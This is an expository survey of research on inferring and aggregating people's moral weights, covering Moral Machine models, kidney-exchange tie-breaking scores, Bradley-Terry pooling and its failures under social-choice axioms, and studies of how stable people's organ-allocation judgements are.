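Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the person cares about others in general, and each α is the weight they give to one particular person. The function is recursive because the same step can be repeated. At the next level, a woman cares about her brother's utility as well as his welfare, so she also cares about the people he cares about.

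Nobody could learn a separate α for everyone they might meet, so the model calculates each α from six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards people with whom one has a cooperative relationship) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). The weights on the six principles add up to one. The weight on self determines γ, and the α for another person is the sum of the weights of the principles that apply to them, plus any special attachment.

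Suppose Ana's weights are 0.4 for self, 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for in-group, 0.1 for all people and 0 for reciprocity, and that her γ is 0.6. Her sister is kin, in-group and a person, so the sister's α is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, while a foreigner's is 0.1. Ana can give up 10 units of welfare to provide 30 units to someone else. Helping her sister has a utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.6 × 30 = 6.8, so she would probably do it. Helping the foreigner has a utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 30 = −2.2, so she probably wouldn't.

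Harsanyi's impartial observer gives everyone the same weight, whereas Ana's weights depend on how people are related to her. Both need interpersonal comparison.

### Working back from choices to weights

An observer can see Ana's choices but not her weights, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer the weights. The observer starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, multiplies it by the probability that someone with those weights would make the observed choice, and rescales the results to add up to one.

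Suppose the observer thinks Ana is equally likely to have the parochial weights above or more impartial weights of 0.4 for self, 0.1 for kin, 0.1 for in-group and 0.4 for all people. The observer then sees Ana give 10 units to her sister when she could have given 20 to a foreigner.

| | Parochial weights | Impartial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of helping the sister | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Utility of helping the foreigner | 1.2 | 4.8 |
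| Probability of choosing the sister | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Observer's belief after one such choice | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Observer's belief after two such choices | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The third row applies the Bradley-Terry rule, where the utilities are the logarithms of the scores. After two choices, the observer is fairly confident that Ana is parochial and can predict how she would treat a cousin the observer has never seen.

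The model also assumes that group members' weights are normally distributed around the group's average, and it infers the average and the individual weights together. The choices of ten members therefore help to estimate the weights of an eleventh. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian estimation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the inference on 20 artificial people in two groups. A simulated learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, most of them made by its own relatives and group. It soon estimated those people's weights well but remained uncertain about the other group's. The artificial people chose by the same formula that the learner assumed, so the simulations show that such learning is possible in principle, but not that children learn this way.

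A learner who knows other people's weights still has to choose her own weights. In the model, she moves them towards those of the people she values and also adjusts them to fit her attachments. If a parochial learner befriends an outsider, she cares about him more than her principles imply, and she can remove the inconsistency by giving more weight to all people. Hatred of an outsider can narrow her principles in the same way.

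In one set of simulations, a quarter of the population formed an attachment to a randomly chosen person in each generation, and impartial principles came to dominate after three generations. When people instead formed attachments mainly to those they met often, who were mostly from their own group, the change took about ten generations.

A person who moves their own moral weights towards those of people they value is aggregating those people's weights in a single mind, without giving everyone an equal say. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could learn values in a similar way. The designers would then have to decide whom the machine should value at the start, which is Seth Baum's question of standing.

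### Breaking characters into features

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) adapted this approach to the Moral Machine dataset. The characters in the dataset's dilemmas are strangers to the respondent, so the model uses their features instead of relationships such as kinship.

The model represents each outcome as 24 counts, which cover the 20 character types and circumstances such as crossing on red. A fixed table converts these counts into 18 more abstract features, such as female, old or non-human. An old woman counts once as old and once as female. A respondent's choice to spare a female doctor therefore also helps predict whether they would spare a female athlete. As in the voting system, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum, but here the sum is over the features of those who survive.

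The model gives each respondent their own 18 weights, drawn from a normal distribution around the average of their group, such as a country. It also estimates which weights are correlated across respondents. If people who put a high value on infants also tend to put a high value on pregnant women, a respondent's answers about infants will improve the estimate of their weight for pregnancy.

### How the group changes an individual's estimate

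Suppose the weight on youth averages 0.8 across a group's members, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Clara, a member, has answered eight dilemmas. Her answers alone suggest a weight of −0.4, a slight preference for sparing the old, but the standard error is 1.0.

A hierarchical model combines the two figures according to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The group's precision is 1/0.25 = 4, and that of Clara's answers is 1. Her estimate is therefore:

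(4 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4)) / 5 = 0.56

The model now predicts that Clara will favour the young. If she gave 80 answers with the same tendency, their precision would be 10 and the estimate for her would fall to about −0.06.

In such a group, most people who seem to favour the old after eight answers have just given a few untypical answers, so moving their estimates towards the average makes predictions more accurate overall. When a model fits one person's answers perfectly, its weights can also grow without limit. The group distribution prevents this by making very large weights implausible.

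But if Clara really does favour the old, the model will misrepresent her until she has answered far more dilemmas than a Moral Machine session contains. If votes were then cast using each person's model, Clara's would go against her own view on questions of age. Hierarchical estimation can therefore add to a minority's disadvantage before any votes are counted. The Moral Machine system's averaging would be less affected, because pulling everyone equally towards the mean leaves the mean unchanged. If the designers instead put Clara in a group that mostly favours the old, the same method would strengthen her apparent preference.

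### Testing the hierarchical model

Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 randomly selected respondents. From these, they drew samples of 4 to 128 people, treated each sample as one group, fitted the model to everyone's first eight answers, and predicted the other five. They compared the hierarchical model with three simpler ones:

- one weight per character, shared by all respondents;
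- one weight per abstract feature, shared by all respondents;
- separate feature weights for each respondent, estimated without any information from the group.

The hierarchical model's held-out accuracy improved as the sample grew, and it outperformed all three alternatives. The separate models did not improve, because they do not use new respondents' answers to predict those of existing ones. Shared feature weights also predicted better than shared character weights. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracies without stating percentages, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gains. A sample of 128 people provides only 640 test answers, so chance alone could shift an accuracy of 75 per cent by a percentage point or two.

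The 1,727 American respondents answered more quickly when the fitted model predicted their choices with more certainty, even though the model had not used response times. This supports the model only modestly, because any model that distinguishes easy dilemmas from hard ones should produce the same pattern.

### What a neural network found

The best of several models can still miss regularities that none of them can represent. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for such regularities in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians an empty car should spare. They modelled the respondents as a single population, without individual weights.

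Their starting model, the hybrid, has 22 parameters. It adds up a utility for each character and applies two rules. One penalises a side if the car must swerve to save it, and the other penalises pedestrians who are crossing illegally. They compared the hybrid with a neural network, a flexible model with more than 3,000 parameters that learns which combinations of inputs matter.

The hybrid correctly predicted 75.6 per cent of decisions in dilemmas left out of the fitting, and the network predicted 76.8 per cent. Always predicting the majority's choice in each dilemma would give 80.4 per cent, though this figure is slightly too high because the same answers are used to make and check the predictions. Most of the models' errors occur because people answer the same dilemma differently, and a single model for everyone makes only one prediction per dilemma.

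The gap is only 1.2 percentage points, but the errors on particular dilemmas are large. One could find these errors by listing the dilemmas where the hybrid differs most from the data. The largest difference is for a dilemma in which 99 per cent of 649 respondents apparently killed four people to save a dog and three cats. Only 11 to 26 per cent did so in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a figure with 649 respondents, so the record is probably faulty.

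Agrawal and colleagues instead looked for the largest differences between the hybrid's predictions and the network's. A network trained on millions of decisions learns from similar dilemmas, so one odd result affects its predictions less. The network predicted that 17 per cent of respondents would kill the four people.

Their conference paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), gives an example of what the simple model missed. A car will hit a pregnant woman crossing illegally unless it swerves and kills a cat crossing legally. 78 per cent of respondents saved the woman, while the simple model predicted 41 per cent and the network 80 per cent. In the simple model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and a cat. Respondents seem to have treated the dilemma mainly as a choice between a human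 and an animal.

The researchers therefore added a term that favours humans in dilemmas between humans and animals, and another that favours the young in dilemmas about age. The website's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas, including these two, so the researchers also added terms for the other four: male or female, fit or fat, high or low status, and more or fewer lives. In further rounds, they added finer distinctions and combinations.

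| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character utilities only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid of both | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two conditions | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

One of the three-way combinations is a dilemma of humans against animals in which the car is heading for the humans, who are crossing illegally. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more automatic search, starting with more than 1,500 terms for individual characters and their two- and three-way combinations. The search ended with 181 terms and an accuracy of 75.8 per cent, below that of the hybrid with just the six contrasts. Combinations of two or three characters cannot express a contrast such as humans against animals,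 which depends on all the characters in the dilemma.

### Three patterns tested on new people

Agrawal and colleagues had searched one dataset so extensively that some of the added terms might have reflected its peculiarities. They selected three patterns, registered their predictions in advance, and recruited 2,086 people online for new experiments.

The clearest result is that participants saved a criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. When the choice was between a person and a dog, they saved the criminal 63 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the circumstances, and the other men 79 to 91 per cent of the time. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

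The second pattern appears when there is no crossing signal, which leaves people's legal position unclear. When a woman was in the car's path and a man was on the other side, participants saved her at a rate about midway between those for legal and illegal crossing. When the man was in the car's path, they saved him 14 per cent of the time, well below the midpoint of 25 per cent. Participants seemed to give the benefit of the doubt only to the person they already preferred. The predictions held in all eight comparisons, which also covered athletes and large people.

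The third pattern is less secure. In the Moral Machine data, respondents were more lenient towards children who crossed illegally alone than towards a child crossing illegally with an adult, saving the side with the child 64 to 72 per cent of the time in the first case and 52 to 61 per cent in the second. Agrawal and colleagues report that three of the four differences they predicted in the new experiment were significant. But the supplementary table in the 2019 version gives 64 to 75 per cent for children alone and 70 to 81 per cent for children with an adult, which reverses the pattern. Either the column headings are swapped or the experiment contradicted the original finding.

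### From good predictions to people's principles

Agrawal and colleagues say their final model identifies moral principles that inform people's judgements. The new experiments support part of this claim, since at least two of the patterns also appear in other people's answers. It is harder to establish whether the terms in the model correspond to anything in people's reasoning.

The fitted weights are a reason for caution because each has meaning only in combination with the other terms in its model. In the final model, a dog has a weight of 0.333, close to a man's 0.339 and higher than an old man's 0.271. The model still strongly favours humans, because a separate term worth 1.034 applies when humans are up against animals. In the 181-term model, a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152, although the two models' accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

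The six contrasts may also result partly from the questionnaire's design, since many of its dilemmas isolate one of them. A respondent who just looks for the visible difference between the options and picks a side will appear to have a principle about that difference, but may give it much less weight in a situation that wasn't designed to isolate it.

Even a pattern that reappears in new experiments can have several explanations. People might save a dog rather than a criminal because they see criminals as less than human, because they want to punish them, or because they expect them to do harm. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the model's general weight for criminals already covers punishment and expected harm, so the extra term for choices between criminals and animals must reflect dehumanisation. That follows only if these motives add up as the model assumes. Perhaps people are more willing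 to punish a criminal when the alternative victim is an innocent animal. The researchers acknowledge that the model's form may be wrong.

Another difficulty is that people with the same values can give different answers. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) formally explains how this happens. It defines an ideal judgement as one that counts an action's effects on everyone, at every future time. People have limited time and attention, so they must simplify. They can treat many individuals as one group, which reduces "moral breadth", or stop tracing consequences after a few steps, which reduces "moral depth". Two people who simplify differently may disagree even though they have the same ultimate values.

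Suppose two Moral Machine respondents both want to save as many lives as possible. One considers only the people in the scenario and ignores the traffic light. The other expects that sparing people who cross on red would encourage more people to do so, and therefore favours those who cross legally. Kim and colleagues' model would give the two respondents different weights for crossing on red, although they differ only in whether they consider long-term effects.

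Kanwal and colleagues conclude that AI systems should not simply imitate human judgements, because imitation would also copy the effects of human limitations. They propose systems whose moral reasoning broadens and deepens as their resources grow. Such systems would help where people share values and differ only in their reasoning. The framework deliberately leaves open which values are right, so it cannot settle a disagreement about whether to prioritise the young over the old.

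Researchers could gather better evidence by asking people how they reached their answers, as has since been done for organ allocation. Kim and colleagues also suggest estimating a person's weights in one kind of dilemma and using them to predict that person's choices in another kind. If Clara's weight on youth in car crashes also predicted which of two patients she would treat first, it would be more plausible that the weight represents a principle she holds. Kim and colleagues left that test for future work, and fitted and tested their model only on car dilemmas.

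## Learned patient priorities in kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would donate one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange matches such pairs so that each donor can give to another pair's patient. Countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to arrange these swaps. The algorithms can give some transplants more weight than others, and in the US exchange a committee sets the weights. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn these weights from ordinary people's moral judgements instead.

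### A tie between two patients

Suppose three pairs have joined an exchange:

| | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | B | A |
| Pair 2 | A | B |
| Pair 3 | B | A |

Pair 2 can swap kidneys with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, because its donor gives only one kidney. Pairs 1 and 3 cannot swap with each other, since a type B patient cannot receive a type A kidney. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one type B patient without a kidney. An algorithm that only counts transplants scores the two swaps equally, so incidental details of the software determine which type B patient receives a kidney.

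Real exchanges also arrange cycles of three or four pairs. Surgeons perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. With hundreds of pairs and cycles this long, finding the largest number of transplants by hand is too hard, so exchanges need an algorithm even when people would be willing to make every decision themselves.

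### From two surveys to eight scores

Freedman and colleagues ran two surveys in 2016 and 2017 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. In the first, 100 people each named four patient characteristics that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

Age came up 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for health problems unrelated to kidney disease. Having dependants came a distant fourth, with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the first three characteristics.

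This step addresses a weakness in Moral Machine, whose designers decided for themselves that victims would vary in gender and profession. However, the counts are rough because the instructions mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its total, and because people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. As Freedman and colleagues note, far more people might have approved of considering a criminal record if the survey had asked about it directly.

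The second survey described fictional patients who were 30 or 70 years old, who before their diagnosis had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and who had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. This made eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs and, for each pair, chose who should receive a single kidney, giving 8,092 answers. The researchers then fitted one Bradley-Terry model to all the answers, with a separate score for each profile and the highest score set to 1.

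| Patient | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drank, no cancer | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drank, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, no cancer | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drank, no cancer | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drank heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drank, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drank heavily, no cancer | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, drank heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

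At either age, the patient who rarely drank but had had cancer ranked above the heavy drinker without cancer. Participants may have penalized drinking because they saw it as a choice, or may have thought that skin cancer in remission hardly matters. The survey did not collect their reasons. Each participant also saw each pair only once, so the data cannot show how often people would change their answers. Later studies of organ allocation examined this.

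### Scores that only break ties

The new algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants without using the scores. It then picks, from the sets of swaps that reach this number, the one whose recipients have the highest total score. In the three-pair example, if the patient in pair 1 is 30, the patient in pair 3 is 70 and they are otherwise alike, pair 2 swaps with pair 1.

The first step always takes priority. If an exchange can help either three patients with low scores or two with high scores, the algorithm helps the three. The researchers imposed this rule because participants had only compared one patient with another, so their answers could not be used to decide whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another.

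Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of daily matching, with pairs joining and leaving the pool and half of the planned transplants failing to go ahead. They ran the simulation 20 times with each algorithm, and both matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs overall. The algorithm without the scores gave every profile roughly the same chance of a match, while the one that used them matched the highest-scoring profile nearly twice as often as the lowest.

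Almost all of this difference was among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor. Type O patients can receive only type O kidneys, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients, so these pairs are the hardest to match. For a patient whose blood type already puts them at a disadvantage, the tie-breaking rule can largely determine whether they get a kidney.

The researchers then replaced the fitted scores with eight nearly equal numbers in the same order: 1, 0.999 and so on down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, and other sets of numbers that kept the order also made little difference.

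### What a ninefold score means

According to the fitted scores, a young patient who rarely drank has a 91 per cent chance of being chosen over a young heavy drinker, if neither has had cancer. The first patient's score is nearly ten times the second's. An algorithm that maximised only the total score would therefore give a kidney to one patient of the first kind rather than give kidneys to nine of the second.

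Nobody in the survey endorsed that trade. The ratio measures only how reliably people choose one patient over the other. If all 289 participants had thought that one patient had a slightly better claim, the fitted ratio would have no upper limit. Freedman and colleagues raise the same objection about their top two profiles, whose scores differ by a factor of more than four.

Using the scores only to break ties removes the worst of the problem, because the algorithm never chooses fewer transplants to get a higher score. When two possible sets of swaps differ by a single patient, as in the three-pair example, only the order of the scores matters.

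The size of the scores can still matter when two equally large sets differ by several patients. Suppose one set would help a patient with the top profile and a 70-year-old who rarely drank but had cancer, while the other would help patients with the second- and third-ranked profiles. The first set has the higher total under the fitted scores, 1.024 to 0.339, but the second has the higher total under the nearly equal scores, 1.997 to 1.995. The simulations suggest that such conflicts are too rare to affect the overall results much.

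A related objection applies even when priorities only break ties. A profile that 51 per cent of people prefer wins a tie between two patients just as surely as one that 99 per cent prefer, so a narrow preference can become a large difference in patients' chances over five years of daily matching.

### One function for everyone's answers

The Moral Machine system fits a separate model to each voter before combining the models. The kidney study does both in a single step, and the Bradley-Terry formula acts as the voting rule.

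The fitted scores make each profile's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. For example, the top profile is predicted to win 81 per cent of its comparisons with the second, 91 per cent with the third, and so on up to 99.7 per cent with the last. The average of these seven predictions is 94.0 per cent, the share of comparisons that the top profile won in the survey.

If every pair is compared equally often, ordering the profiles by score must give the same result as ordering them by total wins. A profile with a higher score has a better predicted chance of beating every other profile, so its predicted total is higher, and its actual total must be too. If a participant's answers follow a ranking, the number of wins they give each profile equals its Borda points. On average, the top profile received 6.6 of a possible 7 wins from each participant.

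A pooled fit therefore shares the Borda count's weaknesses. In the electorate where three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all their pairwise choices gives scores of 1 for A, 1.36 for B and 0.29 for C. The model predicts that B would beat A 58 per cent of the time, although only 40 per cent of the voters prefer B to A. This happens because the model uses the same score for B in both comparisons, and B's unanimous win over C raises that score.

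Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the respondent's identity or mood, or the standard they were asked to judge by. If each option has its own score and all pairs are equally likely to appear, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the options by their Borda scores, averaged over the hidden context.

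One example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from the students' comparisons. Most students come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

Here are two sets of utilities that would lead the students to make the same choices:

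| | Share of students | Gain from reading about the grant, case 1 | Gain, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | −1 | −1 |
| Low-income | 20% | +20 | +2 |
| Average gain | | +3.2 | −0.4 |

In both cases, 80 per cent of answers go against the grant, so a method that uses only the answers must give the same advice in both. Yet mentioning the grant raises average utility in the first case and lowers it in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. A Bradley-Terry fit does recover it, roughly when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. Preferences about the grant don't meet that condition.

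If a minority of participants thought it gravely unjust to give older patients lower priority for kidneys, while the majority only mildly preferred younger patients, the pooled scores would look the same as if both groups cared equally.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that respondents can gain by misreporting. In the five-voter example, if two of A's three supporters falsely rank C above B, the Borda totals become 6 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C, and A wins. As with Moral Machine, respondents would be more tempted to misreport if their answers set real priorities.

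As a remedy, they propose estimating a range of possible utilities for each option, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot responses, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's training data did not show which criterion had been used. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, one version of the model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 32 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead judged each answer by the low end of its range, the figure fell to 13 per cent, with no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. Designers can use this method to detect disagreement, but they still have to decide how cautious to be about it.

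### When the fit overrules everybody

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) checked models fitted to pooled data against two axioms, conditions that an aggregation method should always meet. Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition, requires the result to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires the result to match the majority's choice on every pair whenever those choices form a ranking.

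When every option has its own score, as in the kidney study, a pooled fit with equal numbers of comparisons satisfies the first axiom, because the Borda count does. It fails the second in the five-voter example, where the majority prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, but the fit puts B first.

Eight profiles can each have their own score, but a chatbot has too many possible responses for that, so developers calculate each response's score from its features. Ge and colleagues proved that if the score is a weighted sum of features, a Bradley-Terry fit can violate both axioms, even with every voter's complete ranking.

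A single weighted sum fitted to all voters' choices can rank one option above another even when every voter prefers the second. Suppose two features describe four options: A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1), C is (0, 0) and D is (−0.01, 0.005). Seven voters in ten give the features weights of (1, 3), and the other three give them weights of (−1, 0). The seven prefer D to C by 0.005, and the three prefer it by 0.01. But the weighted sum fitted to all their choices has weights of about (0.42, 0.23), which puts D below C by 0.003.

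This happens because C and D are almost identical, so ranking them correctly does little to improve the fit. The weights are determined by the other five comparisons, where the options differ much more and the voters disagree every time.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, showed that more flexible formulas, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks, can still override a unanimous preference when fitted to data. They had more success changing the data. In an idealised setting where the compared options differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often, a weighted sum respects unanimous preferences, though it can still go against a consistent majority.

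Another approach is to change the rule. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that ranks options by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, as far as a weighted sum can reproduce that ranking without overriding a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms if each voter's ranking fits a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and look for a weighted sum that needs only small corrections to meet the axioms. On one real dataset, their weighted sum without the corrections produced 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. Some violations remained because weighted sums cannot produce every ranking.

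### Changing the weights to suit the context

Survey questions also leave out circumstances that matter in a real decision. The kidney survey, for example, gave participants no expert advice about the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A designer might want to correct for such gaps by changing how much each moral view counts in a particular case.

Szabo and Modgil (2025) find in *Accounting for Context* that this kind of correction can violate the weak Pareto principle, which says that an action every moral theory ranks above another should also rank above it overall. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning hospital can attend to only one of two rooms. The left room contains scarce insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient.

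Act utilitarianism judges each action by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism applies rules where they exist and calculates consequences elsewhere. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under act utilitarianism, and they score 4 and 3 under two-level utilitarianism, so the left room scores higher under both. Act utilitarianism starts with a weight of 0.6 and two-level utilitarianism with 0.4, reflecting how many people support each.

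The robot has little time or computing power, so its calculations of consequences are unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply a theory's weight by 0.1 wherever its score depends on such a calculation. They do this for both theories in the left room, but only for act utilitarianism in the right room, where two-level utilitarianism has a simple rule about saving lives. They then rescale each room's weights so they add up to one.

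| | Left room: score | Left room: weight | Right room: score | Right room: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

The robot goes to the room on the right, although both theories rank the left one higher. With the original weights for both rooms, the left room would have scored 2.2 and the right 1.2.

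Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. In their account of one case, each department at the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men. The university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate, because more women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. They conclude that the robot's choice is not necessarily a mistake, and that methods that ignore context are too limited.

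The example does not support that conclusion well. An unreliable calculation is a good reason to doubt the case for the left room, but the rescaling cancels this doubt. Both theories' weights for the left room fall by the same factor and then return to 0.6 and 0.4, so its total stays at 2.2. The right room wins only because the theory that gave it a zero now counts for less. The comparison with Berkeley also supports the opposite conclusion, since the departmental figures are the better guide to how departments treated women. By the same reasoning, the robot should follow the preference that both theories share.

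### Sampling the population's preferences

A fixed set of scores breaks ties the same way every time, however divided people are. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to represent this disagreement using the same survey data. She assumed that each person has their own weights for a patient's youth, light drinking and freedom from cancer, and that these weights follow a normal distribution across the population. She estimated the distribution's averages and spread from the 289 participants' answers.

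Whenever a pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that pair's donor kidney. The weights represent someone in the surveyed population and do not depend on the donor's own views. As before, the scores only break ties between sets of swaps with the maximum number of transplants.

Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times with each of three algorithms. To measure how well the algorithms satisfied people's preferences, she recorded the position of each recipient's profile in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 (most preferred) to 8 (least preferred).

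| Algorithm | Median average rank of recipients |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all patients | 4.06 |
| One fixed set of scores | 3.66 |
| Weights sampled from the population | 3.24 |

All three algorithms matched about 62 per cent of patients. With fixed scores, patients with the top profile received a kidney almost every time. With sampling, the chances were between those under the other two algorithms. Patients with unpopular profiles did better with sampling than with fixed scores because some draws favoured them.

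The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it appears because the sampling algorithm chooses recipients using the same drawn rankings that are later used to evaluate its choices. The other two algorithms don't use those rankings, so it is unsurprising that the sampling algorithm came first. A fairer test would fit the distribution to some of the participants and measure which algorithm's choices the remaining participants preferred.

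There is still a reasonable argument for sampling. If 91 per cent of people would choose one patient and 9 per cent the other, fixed scores always favour the majority's choice, but sampling sometimes favours the minority's. Unlike the lottery that Feffer and colleagues considered for cars, sampling makes a separate draw for each pair, so no single draw determines the whole exchange.

Equal weights also leave ties to chance, so no patient's age or drinking counts against them. The equal-weight algorithm came last in Freedman's comparison, but her measure is appropriate only if the exchange should satisfy people's preferences about patients. Someone who believes that every patient deserves the same chance would reject that premise, and the second survey, like Moral Machine, gave respondents no way to express that view.

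## Do learned utilities match how people judge organ allocation?

The original kidney survey could not show whether people would give the same answers again, or whether they weigh a patient's features in the fixed way that many models assume. Several of the same researchers have since studied both questions by repeating dilemmas and asking people to explain their answers.

### The same dilemma up to twenty times

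In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave online participants 60 kidney dilemmas per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each dilemma described two patients, and the participant chose which should receive the only kidney. Six dilemmas appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

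One experiment described patients by the life they would gain, child dependants, past drinking and serious crimes. The other used years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The researchers recruited 30 and 82 people, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers requested. The larger experiment showed the six dilemmas twice per session, so a participant who finished answered each one 20 times.

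Stability here means the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. These are the results of the larger experiment:

| Repeated dilemma | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy dilemmas | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Hard dilemma 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard dilemma 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard dilemma 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

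In hard dilemma 2, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant, had waited five years and was underweight. The other would gain 20 years and work longer hours, but had no dependants, had waited three years and was obese. People wavered so much, and the group was so evenly split, that they might well have favoured the other patient if asked on another day.

Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six dilemmas. The stability figures also slightly overstate how consistent people were, because the patient a participant chose more often counts as the usual choice. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would therefore score about 59 per cent on average.

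Accidental clicks do not explain the changes in participants' answers, since participants had to confirm every choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. Haste does not explain them either, because in the hard dilemmas people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in hard dilemma 2. The number of features that differed between the patients mattered little, because one easy dilemma had as many differences as the hard ones.

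The best predictor of changed answers was how similarly the participant valued the two patients. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each participant's answers and calculated the gap between the two patients' weighted sums. In the hard dilemmas, smaller gaps went with more changes (a rank correlation of 0.54). Part of this correlation arises because the researchers estimated the weights from the same answers, and a participant who keeps switching between two patients will get weights that score them about equally. Even so, random utility models predict this pattern, so the result supports them as much as it counts against them.

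A second analysis is more directly relevant to fixed weights. The researchers fitted a separate random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) to each session and counted how often two of these models agreed across all possible pairs of patients.

| Models compared | Smaller experiment | Larger experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Two sessions of a simulated participant who always applies the same rules | 88.3% | 88.6% |
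| Two sessions of the same person | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

People agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than they agreed with one another. Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between real and simulated participants as evidence that people change how they decide from session to session. That may be true, but the simulated participants' choices had no random variation, even when the options were nearly equal. The researchers did not simulate a person with fixed weights and ordinary noise, who would also fall below 88 per cent.

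The samples were small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might be steadier.

### How people explain their choices

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public. Each imagined sitting on a hospital committee, said which features of a patient should count, and then talked through three choices, each between two patients. Two of the choices came from dilemmas on which participants in Boerstler and colleagues' study had wavered.

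Half the interviewees applied thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a weighted sum cannot represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. A weighted sum has to give the step from one child to two the same weight as the step from none to one. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average.

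Some weights also depended on other features. Two interviewees counted dependants only if the dependants, or the patient, were young. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

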